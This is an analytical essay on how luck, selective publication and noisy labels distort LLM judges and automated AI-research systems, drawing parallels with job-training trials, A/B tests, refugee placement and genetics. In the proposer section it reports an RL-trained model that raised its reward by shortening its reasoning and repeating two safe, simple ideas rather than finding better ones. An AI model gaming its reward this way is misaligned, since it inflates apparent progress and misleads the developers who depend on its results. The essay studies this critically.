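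Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts of this kind. Their judge was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it. They also tested 289 other features, suggested by a language model, that the judge might rely on. On average, accuracy was 81.3% when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. The judge seems to use such features somewhat without depending on any one of them. These checks rule out a simple preference for new ideas, but they use the published labels, so they can't show whether repeating the experiments would give the same labels.

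The leaderboard judges look more vulnerable. Nearly all of them favoured newer ideas on the 3σ pairs, which Mule and colleagues attribute to an imbalance in the data and to recent ideas often being stronger. The version that scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' pairs often justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates. Part of what transferred between the two datasets may therefore be the rule that newer methods win. This rule reflects real progress as well as selective publication, but it can't help a laboratory choose among twenty ideas that are all new.

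The judge's predictions may also reflect memory, since Qwen3-8B's earlier training data may have included many of the papers behind the leaderboards. To limit this problem, Mule and colleagues restricted the test from other fields to papers from 2024 or later. Wen and colleagues' rule about publication dates protects against it better, because GPT-4.1's training data can't have included the newer paper in a pair.

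### Explanations that match the label

Attempts to teach judge models to reason added another selection step. Mule and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write comparisons of 2,125 pairs of ideas and kept the 1,369 explanations that chose the labelled winner. When luck makes a label wrong, this filter rejects sound arguments for the better idea and keeps arguments for the lucky one. Bad reasoning also has an even chance of passing, because there are only two possible answers.

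Training Qwen3-8B to imitate these explanations left its score no better than before, at 25.5%, although reinforcement learning later raised it to 68.9%. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own explanations, filtered in the same way, and got 48%, compared with 77% when they trained on the labels alone. They suspect that a model performing close to chance writes mostly unsound explanations, even when its answer is right. Noisy labels would make this worse, but neither study measured their effect.

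### A proposer rewarded for its own results

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a proposer, Qwen3-30B, on experimental results. They built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs it and returns the score. The first task was to improve the training of a small model that solves maths problems, starting from a method with 48.0% accuracy. The second was to lower the loss of a small language model after 25 minutes of training. The proposer wrote 256 ideas per round for the first task and 128 for the second.

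The average reward on the maths task rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds. On the language-model task, where the reward was one divided by the loss, it rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The best result in each round did not improve on either task. Two simple ideas, replacing one standard normalization layer with another and averaging the network's recent checkpoints, made up 51 of the 128 proposals on the language-model task at the start and 119 at the end.

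Si and colleagues attribute this to the risk of failure. An idea whose code didn't run got a reward of zero, and ideas produced after longer reasoning failed more often. The proposer therefore shortened its reasoning and converged on simple changes that reliably ran. They tried to prevent this by rewarding length, penalizing repetition or showing the proposer earlier results, but saw no clear gains before they stopped these attempts.

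The size of the rewards supports this explanation, because the proposer could gain far more by avoiding crashes than by finding better ideas. Even at the end of training, the average reward on the maths task was below the baseline's 0.48. If every idea that ran had only matched the baseline, the whole increase could have come from raising the share of working ideas from 53% to 71%. On the other task, the baseline's loss of 3.255 corresponds to a reward of 0.307. The best idea that stronger models found in a separate search had a loss of 3.141, or a reward of 0.318. If an idea that good failed more than 3.5% of the time, its average reward would be lower than that of a copy of the baseline that always ran.

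Any role for the winner's curse here is an inference. On the maths task, the reward was the highest accuracy reached at any point during training, which tends to favour ideas with erratic results, but Si and colleagues don't measure how much this mattered. The reward on the other task didn't use a maximum, so this bias can't explain why the two simple ideas took over there. A lucky first run can't explain their continued success either, because the proposer kept suggesting them and each proposal got a new run. By the end, each idea was getting about sixty runs per round, which would have averaged out most of the noise.

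Rare ideas had no such protection. As Si and colleagues describe the system, each proposal got one working patch and one experiment. A promising but difficult idea could score zero because of a coding error, which would make the proposer less likely to suggest it again. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the bad luck falls mainly on complicated ideas. Si and colleagues describe failed executions of promising ideas as noise in the reward.

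The best result per round is also a poor measure of progress. Among 128 equally good proposals, the highest score would on average be 2.6 standard deviations of the noise above their true value. As the proposals become more alike, the top score depends more on luck. The best score could therefore stay flat from round to round while the true quality of the best ideas declines.

In the separate search, stronger models were shown examples of earlier results, but their weights didn't change. Any idea that had beaten the baseline once could be used as an example for new variants, which is another form of greedy acceptance. The search still found large gains. The best of 500 ideas on the maths task reached 69.4%, and luck alone would explain its lead over the baseline only if single runs typically varied by about 7 points. When Si and colleagues ran the top language-model idea under the rules of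 the nanoGPT speedrun, it reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline. But the claim that the search beat the best human on the maths task depends on a 0.6-point lead over a student's 68.8%, which a rerun could easily reverse.

### Measuring judgment apart from luck

Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to reduce the influence of luck on the final score. The model chooses experiments using validation scores and never sees the test score that counts. Each model also attempts each task six times. The 95% interval around the leading model's advantage over the experts comes from repeatedly resampling first the tasks and then the attempts. It is wide mostly because the same model can look far better on one task than on another.

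The human baseline is the best of about three expert attempts per task, so luck can raise it. The interval doesn't account for this luck because the resampling treats the winning attempt as fixed. A second attempt by each selected expert would show how much of the baseline was luck.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction on its own, and in this test they measured the noise. They gave models a description of an experiment and earlier results from the same project, then asked them to predict the experiment's validation score. The test covered 1,173 experiments from four tasks. To make the errors comparable, they divided each one by the typical change between earlier scores in that project.

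Using the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gave 0.561. To find out how low the error could go, Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds. From the spread of the results, they estimated that someone who knew the true average score of every experiment would still have an error of 0.211. The best models closed about half the gap between 0.608 and this floor, which puts them near 0.41. The real floor is probably higher, because the reruns didn't include the variation that comes from writing the code again.

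Wen's and Mule's judges lack such a floor. A judge with 77% accuracy may be close to perfect if a fifth of the labels are wrong, or far from it if nearly all the labels are right. The 216 reruns in TasteVal were enough to roughly estimate the noise in a much larger collection, so estimating the floor doesn't require repeating every experiment.

Research judgment also includes how researchers treat noise. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. A proposer that did the same would fill its records with lucky results, and a judge trained on those records would have few repeated runs to estimate the noise from.

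Human preferences are an alternative to experimental labels. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models with experienced researchers on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements, and the benchmark kept only labels they were strongly confident in. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. These labels aren't affected by luck in seeds or test sets, but a model could match them perfectly and still share the researchers' mistakes about which ideas work, as the reviewers' ratings before and after execution illustrate.

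### Does a judge absorb the noise?

None of these studies varies the label noise, or the number of seeds behind each label, and measures the effect on the trained judge. Plesner and colleagues did something similar by inverting rewards at random, but they trained their model to write programs, and random inversions don't imitate selective publication.

A direct experiment would run each idea in a set four times. One judge would train on the first run of each idea and another on the average of all four. A third could train only on ideas whose results passed a threshold. The judges would then predict the outcomes of different ideas, each run often enough to remove most of the noise. If noise only slows learning, the first judge should become as accurate as the second as the number of ideas grows. If selection creates false preferences, the third judge should keep overrating the kinds of ideas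 with noisy results, however many examples it trains on.

A developer can also check an existing judge by rerunning a random sample of the held-out pairs and seeing whether the judge agrees more or less often with the new labels. A judge that has learned real differences should agree more often once the labels depend less on luck. In the twenty-idea example, a judge that agrees with 60% of single-run labels should agree with about 71% of labels based on sixteen runs. If the judge has instead learned which results get published, it should agree less often, because the reruns aren't filtered by publication. For published papers, someone would have to rebuild each method first, but an automated research system that keeps its programs would need only extra computing time.

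## What online experiments, policy trials and genetics learned from rerunning winners

Between 1985 and 1988, 13 sites in the United States tested JOBSTART, a programme of basic education, job training and help finding work for people who had dropped out of high school. Each site randomly assigned applicants to the programme or a control group. At 12 sites the effect on earnings was small and statistically insignificant. At the Center for Employment Training (CET) in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years combined. The US Department of Labor then tried the CET model at 12 other sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than the control group over the third and fourth years, with a standard error of $1,315.

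Luck probably explains only a small part of what looks like a textbook winner's curse. The published comparison implies a standard error of about $1,500 for San Jose, so its gain was more than four standard errors above zero. If the programme had no effect anywhere and all 13 sites were equally noisy, the best site would show a gain of about $2,500 on average, and the chance of one as large as San Jose's would be roughly 1 in 10,000. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, reach the same conclusion with a formal correction, though they had to reconstruct the standard errors because the original data no longer exist.

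Poor copying doesn't fully explain the failure either. Only four of the 12 new sites followed the CET model closely, and participants at those four earned $1,556 less than the control group, with a standard error of $2,607. Other possible causes include a stronger job market and more training available to the control group. CET had also done well in a separate trial with single mothers, and Andrews and colleagues suggest that its ties to San Jose employers may have mattered. A judge trained on the San Jose result could therefore overestimate how well the programme would work elsewhere, even though the measured gain in San Jose was mostly real.

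### Correcting a winner by its lead over the runner-up

In simulations based on the JOBSTART estimates, the winning site's measured effect exceeded its true effect about 85% of the time, and the usual 95% interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. But correcting for this bias changed the actual JOBSTART result little, because San Jose, the winning site, was so far ahead of the others.

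Andrews and colleagues' conditional estimator treats the winner's score as a draw from a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score, since the winner must have scored higher. It estimates the true effect as the value at which a draw from that curve would be equally likely to fall above or below the observed score. The estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, and the method requires no prior.

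If the winner is only just ahead, this correction can be enormous. A truly good option would usually win by more, so a narrow lead suggests a weaker option that got lucky. Andrews and colleagues therefore also propose a hybrid, which first calculates a range wide enough to contain every option's true effect with very high probability, and then applies the conditional method within that range. For two options measured with noise of 1 point, where the winner scores 3, the estimates are:

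| Runner-up's score | Conditional estimate | Hybrid estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2.9 | −3.8 | 0.1 |

These corrections would help little in a search loop whose candidates nearly tie. Shrinkage would treat two scores near 3 as evidence about both options, and with a good prior it would give a more sensible answer.

The second application in *Inference on Winners* is choosing neighbourhoods for families with housing vouchers. In each of the 50 largest US commuting areas, Andrews and colleagues picked the neighbourhoods where children from poor families appeared to do best as adults. The raw estimates put those children's adult incomes 12.25 percentile points higher than in the average neighbourhood where voucher families lived. The hybrid estimate was 10.27 points and the conditional estimate 8.19. The average 95% interval was 1.13 points wide for the raw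 estimates, 3.58 for the hybrid and 21.46 for the conditional method. Most of the expected benefit remained after the hybrid correction, but the raw estimates greatly understated the uncertainty.

With a bell-curve prior, shrinkage also produced 95% intervals that contained the true value in only 1% to just over 80% of simulations, depending on the area. Coverage was lower where the neighbourhoods' true effects fitted a bell curve less well.

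### Inflated results in the next trial

An inflated result can also make the next experiment too small. *A chain as strong as its strongest link* (Gelman, 2023) discusses two articles on education trials that explain why published effects are often at least twice the true size. Researchers who plan a new trial around such an effect may think they have an 80% chance of detecting it when the real chance is closer to 6%.

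Under the usual 5% test, an 80% chance of a significant result requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors, while a 6% chance corresponds to a true effect of about 0.3. A positive estimate from the second trial would therefore have to be at least 6.5 times the true effect to be significant. If it gets published, the next trial starts from an even worse estimate. Gelman adds that researchers who report realistic effects find it hard to compete with those who don't.

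A laboratory can make the same mistake when it uses earlier winners to decide how many seeds to run. If those winners overstate the typical gain by a factor of two, the laboratory needs four times as many seeds as it planned.

### A thousand tests split in half

Internet companies can study the winner's curse on a much larger scale. In an A/B test, a company shows a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with users who see the old version. Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, took 1,026 tests by one product team and randomly split the users in each into two halves, treating one half as the original experiment and the other as its rerun.

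In the first half, 168 tests had a p-value below 0.1. About 103 would have done so if no feature had any effect. The effects in these 168 tests were generally smaller in the second half, especially in tests with fewer than 20 million users. Small effects mostly disappeared, while the largest hardly changed.

This pattern fits a product for which most changes do nothing and a few matter a lot. Deng and colleagues estimate from experience that 70 to 80 percent of changes to a mature product have no chance of moving a measure such as revenue. They therefore built a prior with three parts, one for features with no effect, one for small effects and one with a longer tail for breakthroughs. They fitted it to about half of the tests and tried it on the others. For tests with a p-value below 0.05, the table gives the typical error in the study's units and, after the slash, the share of 95% intervals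 that held up against the second half:

| Estimate | User engagement (68 tests) | Page loading time (75 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw effect | 6.38 / 81% | 6.89 / 81% |
| Shrinkage with a bell-curve prior | 5.47 / 85% | 5.82 / 88% |
| Shrinkage with the three-part prior | 3.33 / 94% | 3.93 / 95% |
| One straight line fitted to all tests | 7.21 / 88% | 7.48 / 83% |

The bell-curve prior reduced the error by about 15%, and the three-part prior by 43 to 48%. The straight line, which predicts the second half from the first and ignores how many users each test had, was less accurate than no correction. The tests ranged from one million to more than 50 million users, so a discount that suited the small ones was too large for the big ones. A developer who applies one discount to every winner in an archive risks the same mistake if some experiments had one seed and others had ten.

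As few as 50 past tests were enough to fit the three-part prior. A rough guess could also help when there were no past tests. A simpler method, which assumed that about one feature in eight has an effect, reduced the typical error for engagement to 3.80. A similar guess worked less well for page loading time, with an error of 5.19.

### Adding up the launched features

A company may care more about the total improvement from all its launches than about each feature. Adding up the measured gains tends to overstate that total, because features are more likely to be launched when chance has inflated their results. In 2018, Minyong Lee and Milan Shen proposed a correction for the total. Deng and colleagues describe their method as suitable for a group of estimates but not for individual ones.

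Suppose a company launches every feature with a measured gain above K. For a feature with true gain g and noise e, the expected contribution of luck to the total is

e × φ((K − g)/e)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. This average includes the cases where the feature fails and contributes nothing. The company adds up the amounts for all the features it tested, launched or not. It doesn't know the true gains, so it uses the measured ones in their place.

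If a company tests 100 features with the same spread and noise as in the twenty-idea example, and launches those that clear a bar of 1.65 points, it launches seven on average. Their measured gains add up to 15.0 points, but their true gains add up to only 3.0. The correction subtracts 14.5 points on average, leaving 0.5. It removes too much here because the measured gains are more spread out than the true ones, but it still reduces the error from 12 points to 2.5. The company can't tell from the corrected total which of the seven features were useful.

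### A different correction for each decision

Berman and colleagues compared corrections in a simulation based on experiments from Optimizely, an online testing platform. In their model, 82% of the new versions had no effect, and each experiment compared between two and ten versions. The best method depended on the purpose:

| Purpose | Method that did best |
|---|---|
| Choosing a version | Raw scores |
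| Estimating the chosen version's value without bias | Cross-fitting |
| Keeping the typical error small | Shrinkage |
| Giving a reliable 95% interval | Empirical likelihood |

Empirical likelihood builds an interval from the data without assuming they follow a bell curve. The ranking also changed with the number of versions. With many versions, corrections that repeatedly resample the data had smaller typical errors than shrinkage.

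No method is best in every case, because removing bias usually adds noise. When a firm tests a challenger against its current version, the corrected estimate may be right on average but too uncertain to justify a switch. Berman and colleagues tested the corrections in simulations where they knew the true effects, so their results don't show how the corrections would perform when the platform's effects differ from the model.

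### When two measures share the same luck

Companies want to know which short-term measures predict long-term success, so that they don't have to wait months for every result. An archive of past tests can mislead them about this if the same users supply both measures, because a group that happens to contain unusually keen users will look better on both, whatever the feature does.

Across many tests, the covariance (the tendency of two measures to rise and fall together) has two parts:

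covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of noise

Suppose features that attract more clicks tend to make users less loyal, with a correlation of −0.5 between the true effects on clicks and loyalty. The true effects on each measure have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the noise in the two measures has a correlation of 0.6, the measured effects have a correlation of +0.38. A model trained on the measured effects would wrongly predict that features with more clicks increase loyalty, and more tests like these would reduce its uncertainty without correcting the error.

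Deng and colleagues warn that measures with closely related true effects often share much of their noise, particularly when they come from similar signals. An analyst can estimate the shared noise from the differences between individual users within each test and subtract it. In the example, about 460 tests would then be enough for the negative relationship to be two standard errors from zero. Measuring clicks in one half of the users and loyalty in the other also removes the shared noise, but each measure then has less data, so reaching the same threshold takes about 1,300 tests.

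AI developers face the same problem when they use an early training score to predict a final one. If both scores come from the same run, a lucky seed can raise both. Developers can avoid this by taking the early score from one run and the final score from another with a new seed, as long as the two runs don't share a lucky baseline or test set.

### Refugees and a model that grades its own choices

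The winner's curse can also affect a policy learned from data. Several countries have used algorithms to decide where refugees should live, to help more of them find work. A model trained on past placements predicts how likely each refugee is to find a job in each place, and a second program picks the placements with the highest predicted employment. Two studies of such systems estimated employment gains of 22 to 75%, based on the models' predictions.

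*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* tested this method on simulated refugees. The simulation copied the mix of refugees and the 43 locations in one of the original studies. Some refugees were more employable than others and some locations had more jobs, but no refugee suited one location better than another. Because each location had a fixed number of places, every possible assignment gave the same expected employment rate.

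Even so, a model trained on 33,000 simulated refugees predicted a false gain of about 60% for 1,000 new ones. Like the original study's model, it combined many small decision trees. Two other kinds of model predicted smaller gains, which were also false. Evaluating the assignments with models retrained on resampled data reduced the bias for some kinds of model but increased it for another.

An unbiased check was available, but it was too noisy to be useful. It counts only refugees whom chance had already sent to the place the algorithm would choose, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. If all 43 locations were equally likely, only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would count. With so few people, the check has wide margins of error, so a wrong but more precise estimate can look more convincing.

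The simulation does not prove that the real algorithms fail. One of the original teams has since started evaluating its system without relying on a model's predictions, and the preliminary results look promising.

The same paper reviewed ten years of articles in *Management Science* that estimated a model, used it to choose a policy and reported the improvement. Of the 55 articles it identified, 53 evaluated the policy with a model's predictions, and 35 of these used the same model they had used to choose it. Only nine gave any margin of error for the gain. The review covers only one journal, and it may have missed some articles because a language model did the first screening.

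If a developer trains a proposer to score well with one judge, a second judge trained on other data from the same archive isn't a reliable measure of progress, because both judges may make the same errors. The developer needs to run some of the proposed experiments.

### Genetic scores built from winners

Geneticists look for variants linked to a disease by comparing many people's DNA at up to millions of positions. To avoid false discoveries, they usually require an effect of at least 5.45 standard errors, a p-value of 5 in 100 million. They then retest the variants that meet this threshold in a new group of people, and only a fraction pass again. Some of those that fail have real effects that the first study exaggerated.

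A genetic risk score adds up the variants a person carries, weighting each by its estimated effect. If researchers include only the variants that passed the test, the score is built from winners. Halving every weight would make its forecasts less extreme but wouldn't change who has the highest score. Shrinkage can improve the ranking only if it reduces the doubtful effects by more than the well-supported ones.

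A simplified calculation shows the possible benefit. Suppose 5% of variants have real effects, which follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three standard errors, and the rest have none. Bayes' rule then shrinks a measured effect of 2 standard errors to 0.16, one of 3 to 1.3, and one of 6 to 5.4. With a large number of unrelated variants, the scores would explain these shares of the inherited differences in risk:

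| Variants in the score | Weights | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | Raw | 31% |
| Those above 5.45 standard errors | Raw | 36% |
| Those above 3 standard errors | Raw | 70% |
| All | Shrunk | 74% |

The strictest threshold excludes nearly all the useless variants but also too many useful ones. Lowering it brings most of the improvement, and shrinkage adds a little more without requiring a threshold. The percentages depend on the assumed effects. Real genomes are more complicated because people inherit neighbouring variants together, so the variants' estimated effects overlap.

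A judge that weighs many features of a research idea has a similar structure, with features corresponding to genetic variants and ideas to people. A developer who keeps only the features with significant effects could discard much of the useful information in the archive. Shrinkage here applies to the learned weights, not to the measured outcomes, so it avoids the double correction that can occur when a developer shrinks a judge's training targets.

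### How far the comparison carries

Like these archives, an automated research system's log can contain thousands of experiments, including the failures that journals leave out, and a developer can use it to estimate how often ideas work. But an online test with millions of users also provides enough data to estimate its own noise well. From a single training run, a developer can estimate the noise from the test questions but not the noise from the seed or from the way someone wrote the code.

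Splitting the users of an online test doesn't reveal that kind of luck either, because both halves use the same version of the feature in the same week. This is like scoring one trained network on two sets of questions. The large improvements that Deng and colleagues found therefore don't show that shrinkage can correct for a lucky implementation. To do that, a developer needs new programs for the same ideas, as in Ning and colleagues' study.

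The prior is also harder to justify for research ideas. Deng and colleagues report that experimenters sometimes doubt whether past tests are relevant to a new one, even though features tested by one product team have much in common. A change to the learning rate and a new source of training data have less in common than those features do. If a developer groups them together, shrinkage may reduce the estimate for the rarer, bolder idea too much. Giving each kind of idea its own group may leave too few results to estimate how much the ideas differ.

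An AI laboratory that has kept its code and data can repeat an experiment under the original conditions in about the time the first run took. The Department of Labor lacked this advantage when it evaluated the CET model. It launched the evaluation in 1992, recruited participants until 1999 and had the full results in 2005, by which time the job market had changed.
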